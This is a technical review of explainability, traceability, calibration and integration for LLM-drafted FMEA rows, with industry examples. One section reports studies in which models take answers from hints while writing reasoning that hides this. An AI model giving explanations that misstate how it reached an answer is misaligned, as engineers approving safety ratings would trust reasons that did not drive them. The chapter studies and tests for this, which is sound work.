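Suppose an LLM drafts an FMEA row for a solvent pump whose shaft seal wears and leaks solvent. It rates the failure severity 9, occurrence 3 and detection 5. Before approving the row, an engineer has to establish why the leak is listed, why its severity is 9 rather than 6, what evidence supports the occurrence rating, and what would change any of these. The last question is easy to forget, but if the plant later pumps water instead of solvent, someone needs to know that the severity rating depended on the solvent.

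The usual answer to the black-box problem that Younus and colleagues describe is to add an explanation. Engineers and developers use that word for three different things:

- an account of how the model computed its answer, such as how much each sensor reading added to a predicted risk
- a reason that an engineer can check, such as "the solvent is flammable"
- a trail to the source, such as the work orders behind an occurrence rating

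A row can have an accurate account of the model's computation, a good engineering reason for its rating, or a traceable source without having the other two. The account of the computation can be exact even when the model is wrong. A solvent's flammability may be a good reason for a severity of 9 even if the model arrived at the 9 in some other way. A rating can also be traced to a document that is ten years out of date.

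According to the survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), many explanations are intended only for the model's designer, although developers, managers and mechanics may need different ones. A developer looking for faults in a model needs to know how it computes its answers, while an approver mostly needs reasons and sources that can be checked.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024) gives a good example of an explanation that can be checked. When its model raised an alarm about an air leak, the explanation was a one-line rule about a reading above 1.5 at valve H1 in the compressor module. A mechanic can inspect that valve. The alternative, a chart of how much each of several readings contributed, contains more information but is less useful to a mechanic. The rules identified the right cause in all three failures studied, but this is a small sample.

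### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Charts of that kind usually come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for explaining single predictions of a numerical model. According to *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023), SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

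Suppose a model predicts the risk that a pump will fail within a month:

| Vibration | Temperature | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.05 |
| High | Normal | 0.25 |
| Normal | High | 0.10 |
| High | High | 0.50 |

A pump with both readings high has a predicted risk of 0.50, which is 0.45 above the baseline. SHAP divides the 0.45 between the inputs by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes.

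| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Temperature first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Vibration gets a credit of 0.30 and temperature 0.15, and the two add up to 0.45. With n inputs there are n! orders, and the credit of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

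The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have their actual values. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software uses shortcuts or approximations.

The credits don't show how much the prediction would change if a reading changed. Temperature has a credit of 0.15, but if it returned to normal and vibration stayed high, the predicted risk would fall by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.25. If only vibration returned to normal, the risk would fall by 0.40, although its credit is 0.30. The credits are smaller than these falls because 0.20 of the rise in risk occurs only when both readings are high, and SHAP splits that part equally between them. An engineer can find the effect of a change by changing the inputs and running the model again.

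The credits also don't show causes. A worn bearing can produce both the vibration and the heat. Clamping the pump housing might lower the vibration reading and bring the predicted risk down to 0.10, but the bearing would still be worn. An FMEA team that copied "high vibration" into the cause column would be recording a symptom.

SHAP also explains wrong predictions as readily as correct ones. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) uses it to explain the best of several models that predict how close a part in Scania trucks is to failing. On the test data, that model put 3,052 of 5,045 trucks in the most urgent class. It found 51 of the 60 trucks that belonged there, but the other 3,001 it flagged were false alarms. SHAP can chart each false alarm as neatly as a correct prediction, with credits that still add up.

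People don't easily spot a model's errors from SHAP charts. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports a user test in which 22 participants saw SHAP explanations for a case that the model had misclassified. Fifteen gave the right label for the case, but they often failed to predict the model's answer. Apparently, they worked out the right label themselves and assumed that the model had given the same one.

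SHAP is better suited to checking which inputs a model relies on in general. Younus and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ding and colleagues, who trained six kinds of model to predict the remaining strength and failure mode of concrete columns corroded by chloride. SHAP showed that corrosion of the stirrups (the steel loops around the main bars) and the axial load ratio (the load on a column relative to its capacity) strongly influenced the predictions. A structural engineer would expect both to matter. If the most influential input had been the laboratory that tested the column, the engineer would have had good reason to reject the model.

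### Testing an LLM's stated reasons

An LLM can explain its output in fluent English, which is easier to read than a SHAP chart but harder to interpret. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information in the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. If the information affects the answer directly instead, the written reasoning is unfaithful, because it sounds plausible but isn't how the model reached the answer.

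The standard test adds a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular wrong answer is right. Models often switch to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, according to the studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). Some also keep writing out their reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) adds that reordering multiple-choice options can have the same effect as a hint.

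FMEA prompts often contain many hints about the answer. If the prompt includes last year's table, in which a solvent leak at a seal had a severity of 9, the model may copy the 9 and then justify it by the solvent's flammability. The approver would see a sound engineering argument and mistake it for a fresh assessment.

How often this happens depends on the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models, all from early 2025 or before, were substantially more faithful than models that don't work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning also tends to be more faithful when the model can't solve the task without it. This is mildly encouraging for tracing a chain of causes through several components, but less so for a severity rating that the model can produce immediately. The evidence on model size is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*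 reports that larger models may be less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that they are generally more faithful.

An engineer can test a model's stated reason without access to its internals. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For the pump, the engineer would replace "solvent" with "water" in the prompt and leave everything else alone. If the severity drops from 9 to 4, flammability probably did matter. If it stays at 9, something else produced the rating, and the engineer could next remove last year's table from the prompt to see whether that was the source. Each version of the prompt needs several runs because the ratings vary.

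This is worth doing for a sample of rows when a company is deciding how far to rely on a model. When an engineer approves a single row, faithfulness matters less than whether the reason is true and sufficient. The engineer can look up the solvent's flash point in a data sheet, regardless of how the model arrived at its rating of 9.

Checking whether a reason is sufficient requires knowledge of the method. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 use a formal method from the US nuclear regulator to analyse how operators of a nuclear plant might fail to handle a ruptured steam-generator tube. The technical content was coherent, but two experts in the method found that the analysis skipped required steps, including the task analysis, and mixed in terms from other methods. It also named the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability.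 An FMEA approver could meet the same problem in a sentence such as "occurrence is low thanks to proven design", which looks like a reason but has no support if the design is new.

### Following a row back to its source

If an approver can trace a row to its source, they can check it without relying on the model's explanation of its own output. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of LLMs in safety engineering, includes 29 papers on FMEA. Some of the work it covers uses retrieval from earlier analyses, failure reports and manuals. Other work stores the facts in a knowledge graph, where each link between two items is a separate statement that someone can inspect.

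Bahr, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis*, combined the two for an FMEA of battery production for electric cars. Their graph has five kinds of item: process steps, failure modes, effects, causes and measures. One of their examples consists of four links:

- A cold solder joint occurs at the soldering process.
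- A cold solder joint results in an intermittent connection.
- A cold solder joint is due to inadequate heating.
- Inadequate heating is improved by increasing the heating temperature.

The full graph has 3,107 items and 4,576 links. When a user asks a question, GPT-4 translates it into a formal query, which the database runs on the graph. If the query returns nothing, the system searches for text with a similar meaning instead. GPT-4 then writes an answer from the results, and the user can click to see the retrieved entries.

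The formal query makes a large difference for questions that involve numbers, such as how many failure effects have a severity above 5. A query can go through the whole graph to count them, while a similarity search that returns the three closest entries can't count the rest. Bahr and colleagues compared three versions on questions with verified answers. Context recall is the share of statements in the verified answer that the retrieved entries support, and context precision is higher when the relevant entries come first.

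| Version | Context recall | Context precision |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search on the table, split at random | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Similarity search on the graph | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Formal query, then similarity search | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Even the best version retrieved support for less than half of what the verified answers contained. An approver who clicks on the retrieved entries can see that they are relevant, but not which entries are missing.

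Ten people, some of them FMEA experts, also compared the system with the original Excel table. They averaged 1 minute 19 seconds per task with the system and 1 minute 51 seconds with Excel, and rated the correctness of what they found at 4.71 out of 5 with the system and 4.38 with Excel. The experts said that seeing the retrieved entries helped them trust the answers. The ratings and comments are users' own opinions, so they show that people like visible sources but are only weak evidence that the answers were right.

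For similarity searches, the system displays the distance between the question and each entry as a sign of uncertainty. This helps users spot irrelevant entries, but an entry can match the question perfectly and still be wrong. Bahr and colleagues consider the results of formal queries highly reliable because they come straight from the FMEA data, but this holds only if GPT-4 wrote the right query. A query for the wrong welding step would still return real entries, so the fallback search would not start. Showing the query in plain words next to the answer would let the user catch the mistake.

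This system traces its output back only to the old FMEA, which is itself a set of judgments. An approver who wants to know why a cold solder joint has an occurrence rating of 5 also needs a link to inspection counts or, as in Raj's *Plant Memory*, to individual work orders.

### Evidence and confidence at Westermo

The Swedish company Westermo makes network equipment and tests it every night. When a test fails, an engineer searches the logs of several devices for the cause. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* describes a trial in which GPT-5.4 did this search and wrote a report with separate fields for the root cause, confidence in that cause, evidence, reasoning steps, next steps, assumptions and limitations. An FMEA row could include similar fields.

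Six Westermo practitioners assessed reports on two real failures. They found the evidence field among the most valuable because it pointed them to the relevant log entries, even when they rejected the proposed cause. They wanted direct links to those entries and complained that wrong timestamps made some hard to find. They also found the next steps helpful. They found the reasoning steps unnatural, and one participant remarked that people probably can't explain their own reasoning steps either. They thought several fields, including the assumptions, could be hidden at first. Hiding the assumptions would be a mistake in an FMEA, because a rating often depends on an assumption about use or maintenance that the approver has to confirm.

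The practitioners also worried about plausible but wrong conclusions. If the report describes part of a log as normal, one of them said, "then you might not even think about looking there." A wrong idea could keep influencing the investigation after the engineer had put the report aside.

A report from a single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.07. Dividing the work among several agents took about 130 seconds and cost twice as much, with no consistent gain in the ratings. The study had no independently established causes to compare with the reports, so it can't show how often GPT-5.4 was right or what its confidence values meant. The practitioners found those values hard to interpret.

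### Checking whether confidence is calibrated

Confidence values are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so about 90% of the rows with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. To check this, a company needs a set of rows that engineers have assessed without seeing the confidence values. The next table uses invented results for 200 rows.

| Stated confidence | Rows | Correct rows | Share correct | Gap |
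|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 74 | 74% | 16 points too high |
| 0.7 | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points too high |
| 0.5 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points too low |

The average gap, weighted by the number of rows, is 0.50 × 16 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 5 = 10.5 percentage points. The overconfidence in the top group is real, since the 95% interval for 74 correct rows out of 100 is about 65% to 82%. The gap in the bottom group could be chance, because the interval for 22 out of 40 is about 40% to 69%.

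The company can correct the values by replacing "0.9" with "74% of such rows were right". This also works for labels such as "high" and "medium". But even after this correction, the confidence hardly separates correct rows from wrong ones. An approver who skipped the highest-confidence group would miss 26 of the 65 wrong rows. A model that gave every row 67.5% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this set, because 135 of the 200 rows are correct, but its confidence wouldn't help an approver decide which rows to check.

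Calibration can also differ between kinds of row. A model may be well calibrated on the many rows with a severity of 3 but overconfident on the few with a severity of 9, so the company should check the high-severity rows separately, even if there are very few. The company should repeat the check when the model or the prompt changes. Confidence values cover only the failure modes that the model listed, so they don't show whether it left any out.

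### Accepting wrong suggestions

Engineers distrust black boxes, but they can also accept a model's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Engineers reviewing an FMEA make an error of commission if they approve a wrong rating, and an error of omission if they don't notice that a failure mode is missing.

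In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report a factory experiment in which explanations reduced both distrust of the AI and over-reliance on it. Workers at a Siemens electronics plant each inspected 200 product images for defects. All of them saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had located a possible defect. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in X-rays.

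| | Siemens, score only | Siemens, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on defective cases and accuracy on sound ones. The heatmap helped the Siemens workers follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, without slowing them down. The radiologists followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. They still did better overall, because most of its predictions were right.

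The difference probably comes from how easily each group could check the AI. A Siemens worker could compare the product with a picture of a faultless one and see at once whether a component was missing at the marked spot. A faint shadow on a lung stays ambiguous even when a heatmap points to it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with solving the task alone. In an FMEA, an engineer can check "the drawing shows no second seal" by looking, much as the worker could, but "this failure is unlikely in service" is harder to verify.

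Written explanations, the kind an LLM supplies, have a poorer record. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but participants overruled wrong advice only 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants first chose an answer that differed from a wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion came with a text explanation, those without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, and those with AI experience did so 36.9% of the time.

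Professional experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but perhaps less than an engineer would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), professional pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. One of eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering that its traffic might be too heavy. With three versions of an AI system that recommended Hanover, the numbers were six, four and three out of eight. With groups this small, only the difference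 between one and six is too large to attribute to chance.

These results may overstate the problem for engineers working on their own products. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported such a bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did their real work. But some features of an FMEA encourage people to accept what they see. The table is long, and the pilots interviewed for *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) rejected the idea of checking every AI recommendation. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If a tool lets engineers accept a row with one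 click but requires a written justification to reject one, they will therefore approve some rows they should have rejected.

A company can measure over-reliance by planting errors. Suppose a draft has 200 rows, 20 of them deliberately wrong and the rest known to be right. A reviewer accepts 171 of the 180 right rows (95%) and 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%). *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of excessive reliance. One is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, and this reviewer shows it only slightly, accepting 91.5% of rows when 90% are right. The reviewer does not show another sign, which is accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones. But the reviewer still approved 12 errors, so the share of planted errors accepted is a more useful measure, especially among high-severity rows.

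### Reviewing a draft or starting without one

Planted errors test whether reviewers catch wrong entries. Omissions are harder to prevent, because an explanation can only accompany a row that exists. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an AI draft makes reviewers worse at finding what is missing, for four reasons: the draft shapes what they count as a failure, checking its rows takes up most of their time, they doubt hazards the AI didn't list, and managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

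Siddique puts numbers on this. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The draft narrows the engineer's view to 80% of the possible failures, leaves 30% of the effort for independent search, and leads the engineer to keep 70% of the findings that the AI lacks. The schedule shrinks to 60%. The engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is then

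0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086

and the two together find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, well below the 85% of the engineer alone. If the engineer first writes an independent analysis and then asks the AI for gaps, the model gives 90%.

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven, because the 90% assumes no time pressure. Reviewing the draft without time pressure would give 70%, so most of the gap remains. Siddique states that reviewing a draft is as good as working alone once the AI finds 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84%. These results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers lose so much of their ability. The Siemens experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption, at least for errors that people can see.

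The recommendation to think first has better support than the numbers. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. An FMEA team can apply this with little effort by listing the failure modes of the most critical components, and rating their severity, before opening the AI's draft. The team can then concentrate on the differences between its list and the draft.

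### Tested performance against explanation

One could argue that a company should spend its money on testing a model rather than on explaining its ratings. Engineers use pressure sensors without following the physics inside them, because someone has tested the sensors. By this argument, if a model's ratings have proved right in 98% of cases on a fair test, a reason for each rating adds little, and the experiments above show that a fluent reason can make people accept a wrong answer.

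The Siemens experiment partly contradicts this, since good test results don't help much if the people using the model can't tell when to follow it. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, but workers who saw only its score reached 88.6%, partly because they overruled correct predictions.

Nobody has enough examples of rare, severe failures for a convincing test. Such a test would need roughly 300 examples of a fatal pump fire, for instance, and no company has that many. Siddique adds that before a product is in use, engineers can't verify that an analysis contains every hazard. Severity also depends on the setting, so a test in one setting doesn't establish the rating in another.

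Both arguments are right, but about different rows. For common, minor failures, a company can compare hundreds of the model's ratings with what happened later. If the ratings were accurate, engineers can approve similar rows with only spot checks. For a severity of 9 or 10, the approver needs evidence independent of the model, such as a data sheet, a calculation or a test report. If there is none, the team should work out the rating itself.

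## Fitting AI into existing FMEA work: data systems, staff and sign-off

An AI tool can draft good failure modes and do well in tests but still change very little at a company. If nobody opens the file of drafts when the design changes, the FMEA will soon be out of date. Fitting AI into existing work is the fifth obstacle Younus and colleagues list, and few projects have got far enough to meet it. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out steps themselves. Three quarters described systems at the prototype or early validation stage, and only eight (9.1%) had evidence close to real deployment.

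### One design change in four systems

Suppose a company makes pumps for food plants, and a customer wants one that can withstand steam cleaning at 130 °C. The designer changes the shaft seal from nitrile rubber to EPDM, which resists steam much better. But EPDM swells in mineral oil, and the assembly instructions still specify a mineral-oil grease, so the new seal could leak, which the old one would not have done.

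An AI tool that is supposed to notice this needs access to at least four systems.

| System | What the tool must read | What it may write |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements database | The new cleaning requirement, and the others that affect the seal | A flag on any requirement that no FMEA row covers |
| Design model | The old and new seal, and everything that touches it, including the grease | Nothing |
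| FMEA software | Existing rows for the seal, the rating scales and the current tests | Draft rows with the part number, the design version and the status "unapproved" |
| Maintenance database | Past seal failures, with the seal material and running hours | A proposed failure code such as "seal swollen" |

A tool that reads only the requirement and the old FMEA would probably lower the occurrence rating for heat damage and change nothing else. It can find the new failure only if it also reads about the grease. The tool's write access needs tighter limits than its read access, because a wrong entry in an approved FMEA can go unnoticed for years, while a wrong draft wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time.

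The maintenance database is often the least prepared of the four. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* used real data from 11 chillers, whose work orders in IBM's Maximo software had no failure labels. The IBM researchers generated the 137 missing codes. They also turned the work orders, alerts and codes into objects with fixed fields and written descriptions, because an LLM has trouble with such records when they lack structure. For the pump, one of those fields should be the seal's part number. Without it, failures of both rubbers are counted together, and the occurrence rating isn't accurate for either.

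Many FMEAs are still done in spreadsheets. The same is true of FMEDA, a version of FMEA that also estimates how many electronic faults a system can detect. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes FMEDA as largely manual, spreadsheet-driven and expensive.

An LLM can easily read a spreadsheet, but a cell that contains "seal" doesn't identify the part or the design version, and "row 412" refers to a different failure as soon as someone inserts a row above it. Engineers copy the file for the next product, and later changes to one copy don't appear in the other. Nothing alerts anyone when a requirement changes. If the LLM adds rows to one copy while an engineer edits another, somebody has to merge them by hand.

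Adding four columns would fix much of this: a permanent row number, the part number, the requirement number and the design version. Filling them in for a table of 2,000 rows would take about 33 hours at a minute per row. A simple script without AI could then list every row that refers to an old version of the seal.

Andreasyan and colleagues propose a knowledge graph that links each requirement to its implementation, tests, evidence and the relevant clause of the safety standard. An LLM would then draft FMEDA entries from material in the graph. The proposal is plausible, but theirs is a perspective paper with no experiments to test it.

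### What SysML v2 would add

SysML is a standard language in which engineers model a product's requirements, parts, connections and behaviour. In a SysML model, a part such as a seal is a single object that every diagram refers to. If FMEA rows refer to the same object, software can find the rows that a change to the part affects.

The older version, SysML v1, extends a language for modelling software, and its definitions are fairly loose. *Cross-Organizational SysML Model Integration* (2026) explains that companies and even single projects add their own extensions and model at different levels of detail, so meanings change when partners exchange models. SysML v2 defines its elements and relations precisely. *LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2025) lists its text notation as another improvement. This notation suits LLMs, which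 work with text, and lets ordinary version-control software show that only the seal's material has changed since last week.

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes four ways to connect system models with FMEA. Software can transform the model into an FMEA, or a package in the modelling tool can produce one, and neither needs human supervision at that stage. Custom algorithms outside the modelling tool can produce a preliminary FMEA that safety experts then revise. Engineers can also add failure information to the standard diagrams by hand, but this takes the most work and doesn't produce an FMEA table. An automatically generated table can still be incomplete, because it leaves out anything missing from the model, such as grease.

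Companies have been slow to adopt such models. *Cross-Organizational SysML Model Integration* finds that many use them only for single projects or products and rarely across the whole company, let alone with suppliers. For version 2, *SysTemp* (2025) counted fewer than 150 available examples in June 2025, and the existing parser, which checks whether a model follows the rules of the language, didn't describe the errors it found. The Object Management Group, which maintains SysML, didn't adopt the final specification until later that year. A company with ten years of v1 models still has to convert them and retrain its engineers, and it benefits little until its suppliers do the same.

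LLMs could reduce this work by translating written specifications into SysML v2. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) cites earlier research that found inconsistencies and invented elements in such models, and it describes conformance in industrial modelling tools as an open question. If an LLM writes the system model and then drafts the FMEA from it, any part missing from the model will also be missing from the FMEA. Comparing the two won't reveal the omission, so engineers should check the model against the parts list before the FMEA is drafted.

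A company that has only spreadsheets doesn't need to wait for SysML v2. The part and requirement numbers in the four extra columns will also be useful if it later moves to a system model.

### Where to run the model

An FMEA lists a product's weaknesses, often before the product is public, and includes the risks the company decided to accept. It may also contain a customer's confidential drawings. Where the LLM runs determines who else could see this information.

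| Option | What it costs | What it exposes | Who controls the model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| External service | A fee per use and little equipment | Prompts and documents go to the supplier, under its terms on storage and access | Mostly the supplier |
| Private cloud | Rented capacity, plus staff to configure and secure it | Data leave the company's buildings but stay in an environment that it controls | The company, within what the cloud supplier offers |
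| Own servers | Hardware, electricity and specialist staff | Nothing to outside suppliers, if the company sets it up properly | The company |

Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, describe this as a trade-off between a model's abilities, its cost and control over data. An external service gives quick access to more models, but confidentiality agreements, export controls and privacy law may rule it out. They apply the same restrictions to logs. A company can keep its FMEA on its own servers and still leak it by sending its prompt logs to an outside monitoring service.

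Confidentiality and control over the model version are better reasons for a company to own its AI servers than saving money. Suppose a carmaker has 400 design FMEAs of 5,000 rows each, and each row takes 100 tokens. Reading them all once takes 200 million tokens, and five separate checks take a billion. If a hosted model costs $3 per million tokens, a complete review costs $3,000. Suppose a server costs $250,000 and lasts four years, and running it takes half of an engineer's time, which costs $60,000 a year. That comes to $122,500 a year, so the company would have to run about 41 complete reviews a year before the server became cheaper. These prices are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the text that the model writes, but few companies would review everything that often.

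A cloud-hosted system can still follow a careful procedure. AWS re:Post's *DFMEA Agentic Review System* presents a sample system on Amazon's cloud that reviews design FMEAs, pauses at four points for a human decision, and produces an audit record that nobody can alter afterwards. Because it is a vendor's demonstration, it shows what a company can build but not how well the system works. A company that runs a model internally would still have to build the same pauses and records.

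### Reviewing 400 FMEAs at SAIC

The Chinese carmaker SAIC chose internal hosting for one of the largest published uses of AI in FMEA. SAIC's passenger-car branch developed the system, which Shanghai's industry commission (上海经信委, 2026) describes in *DFMEA审核从“抽检”到“全检”，单份审核效率提升80%*. According to the title, design FMEA reviews went from spot checks to full checks, and efficiency per document rose by 80%.

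Engineers write the FMEAs and the system reviews them. A vehicle project can involve hundreds of design FMEAs, and SAIC's have between 2,000 and 20,000 rows each. Four hundred of the shortest would have 800,000 rows, which would take a person more than 2,200 hours to read at ten seconds per row. Reviewers therefore used to check only a sample, and they applied different standards. Lessons from earlier development and after-sales problems were also scattered across several systems.

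SAIC divided the review among five agents. One checks the quality of the failure entries, including whether severity ratings follow the rules. Two check that engineers have closed known problems and analyse how those problems escaped detection. Another sorts problems into categories, and the last summarises the points that need attention. The agents extract failure modes, causes, controls and ratings from spreadsheets and structured files. People recheck the results under a procedure with deadlines and follow-up on corrections. Once someone confirms a conclusion about a new problem, the system adds it to the knowledge base for later reviews.

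The main model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. The whole system runs inside the company, controls access by role and logs operations. The design includes a "cloud" cluster of graphics processors, which must be private if the data never leave the company.

Most of the numbers in the account are specifications, with a "≥" or "≤" in front of them:

| Figure | Kind |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of document content read correctly | Specification |
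| Relevant material found in at least 90% of searches | Specification |
| At most 1 minute for one FMEA, and 30 minutes for a full batch | Specification |
| Available at least 99.9% of the time | Specification |
| More than 400 FMEAs and 3,000 problems | Stated scale |
| Efficiency per document up 80% | Reported result |

Even a system that meets the specifications could make many errors. If the 95% refers to rows, it could misread 1,000 rows of a 20,000-row FMEA. The 80% could mean either that reviewers handle 80% more documents per hour, which cuts the time for each one by 44%, or that each document takes 80% less time, which lets them handle five times as many.

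Checking every FMEA can also take more human time. If reviewers used to sample 40 of 400 FMEAs and now check all 400, spending a fifth as long on each, their workload doubles. The extra time may well be worthwhile, since they would otherwise have left 360 FMEAs unread.

None of the figures above measures the share of real faults that the agents find, which is the figure an engineer would most like to have. The Shanghai commission also has an interest in reporting success. Its *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025), a plan for AI in manufacturing, aims to get 3,000 manufacturers using AI within three years and to promote 100 model applications. The SAIC account belongs to a series of guides to such applications. The account is therefore good evidence that a carmaker can connect LLMs to hundreds of large FMEAs, but weak evidence that this improved the FMEAs.

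Reviewing is still a sensible first use. If the agents miss a fault, the FMEA is no worse than before, as long as people don't check less carefully because they expect the agents to find everything.

### Veteran engineers at Ford

Ford said in June 2026 that relying on automated quality systems had not produced the results it wanted. *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* (TTNews) quotes vehicle engineering executive Charles Poon as saying "mistakenly we thought" that AI plus the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. The Next Web (2026), which credits The Verge with the first report, adds that experienced engineers had left before their knowledge got into the automated tools.

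Ford hired veteran engineers, many of them former employees. Ford (2026) puts the number at roughly 300, while a spokesperson told Fortune it was more than 350 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). The engineers run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for possible failure points before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. According to Antipov (2026), in *Ford — сто лет на рынке, миллионы машин — доверила ИИ*, they help decide which data to collect and how to interpret anomalies.

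In the same month, Ford came first among mass-market brands in J.D. Power's annual survey of new-car quality, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles. Ford says this was 41 fewer than a year earlier.

Ford's statement doesn't mention FMEA, although the weekly reviews have much the same purpose. Ford still uses AI. Its camera systems check hose and electrical connections in 33 plants, and it runs hundreds of thousands of automated software tests. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the veterans, because Ford made other changes too. It merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams into one organisation in 2023, replaced about two thirds of that organisation's senior leaders, and brought suppliers in earlier.

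The survey covers the first three months of ownership, so it would miss a brake part that cracks after six years. The largest gain was in infotainment. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States, though recalls mostly reflect older designs. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) classifies the case as an AI incident, but it relies on the press coverage and adds no independent evidence that AI caused particular defects.

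The most relevant lesson for FMEA is that a company that wants a model to use its engineers' experience has to record it while they still work there. An archive of old FMEAs won't be enough, because it contains the team's conclusions but usually few of the reasons for them, and almost none of the failures that someone quickly ruled out in a meeting.

### An agent that runs verified tools

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues built an agent for GKN Aerospace in Sweden to prepare the loads for a strength analysis of a jet engine's rear structure. Its design shows how to limit what an LLM does. The agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the input files and writes a script, but an established company program does the engineering calculation.

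Compared with the previous analysis, the input files had a new format, imperial instead of metric units, and new names for some points on the structure. The customer had also asked for all forces in one direction to be corrected by a factor of 1.04. An ordinary script would have stopped at the new format. The units and the correction factor are more dangerous, because a script can run without accounting for them and still produce a result. Reading pounds-force as newtons would make every load less than a quarter of its true value.

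The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, handled all four changes in each of ten runs. Two engineers also tried it. One delegated the whole task and checked the result at the end, while the other worked step by step. Both got the same answer.

Ten successes on one task are encouraging, but they only show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time on that task. The reference answer was also the output the first engineer got from the agent. A company expert checked it independently, so it is probably right, but a reference calculated without the agent would have been more convincing.

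This division of labour would transfer well to FMEA, though nobody tested that here. An LLM could interpret a technician's note or propose a cause, while ordinary programs count the failures, convert units and look up the Action Priority. Engineers would then need to check only the interpretation, because the calculations would always follow the same code.

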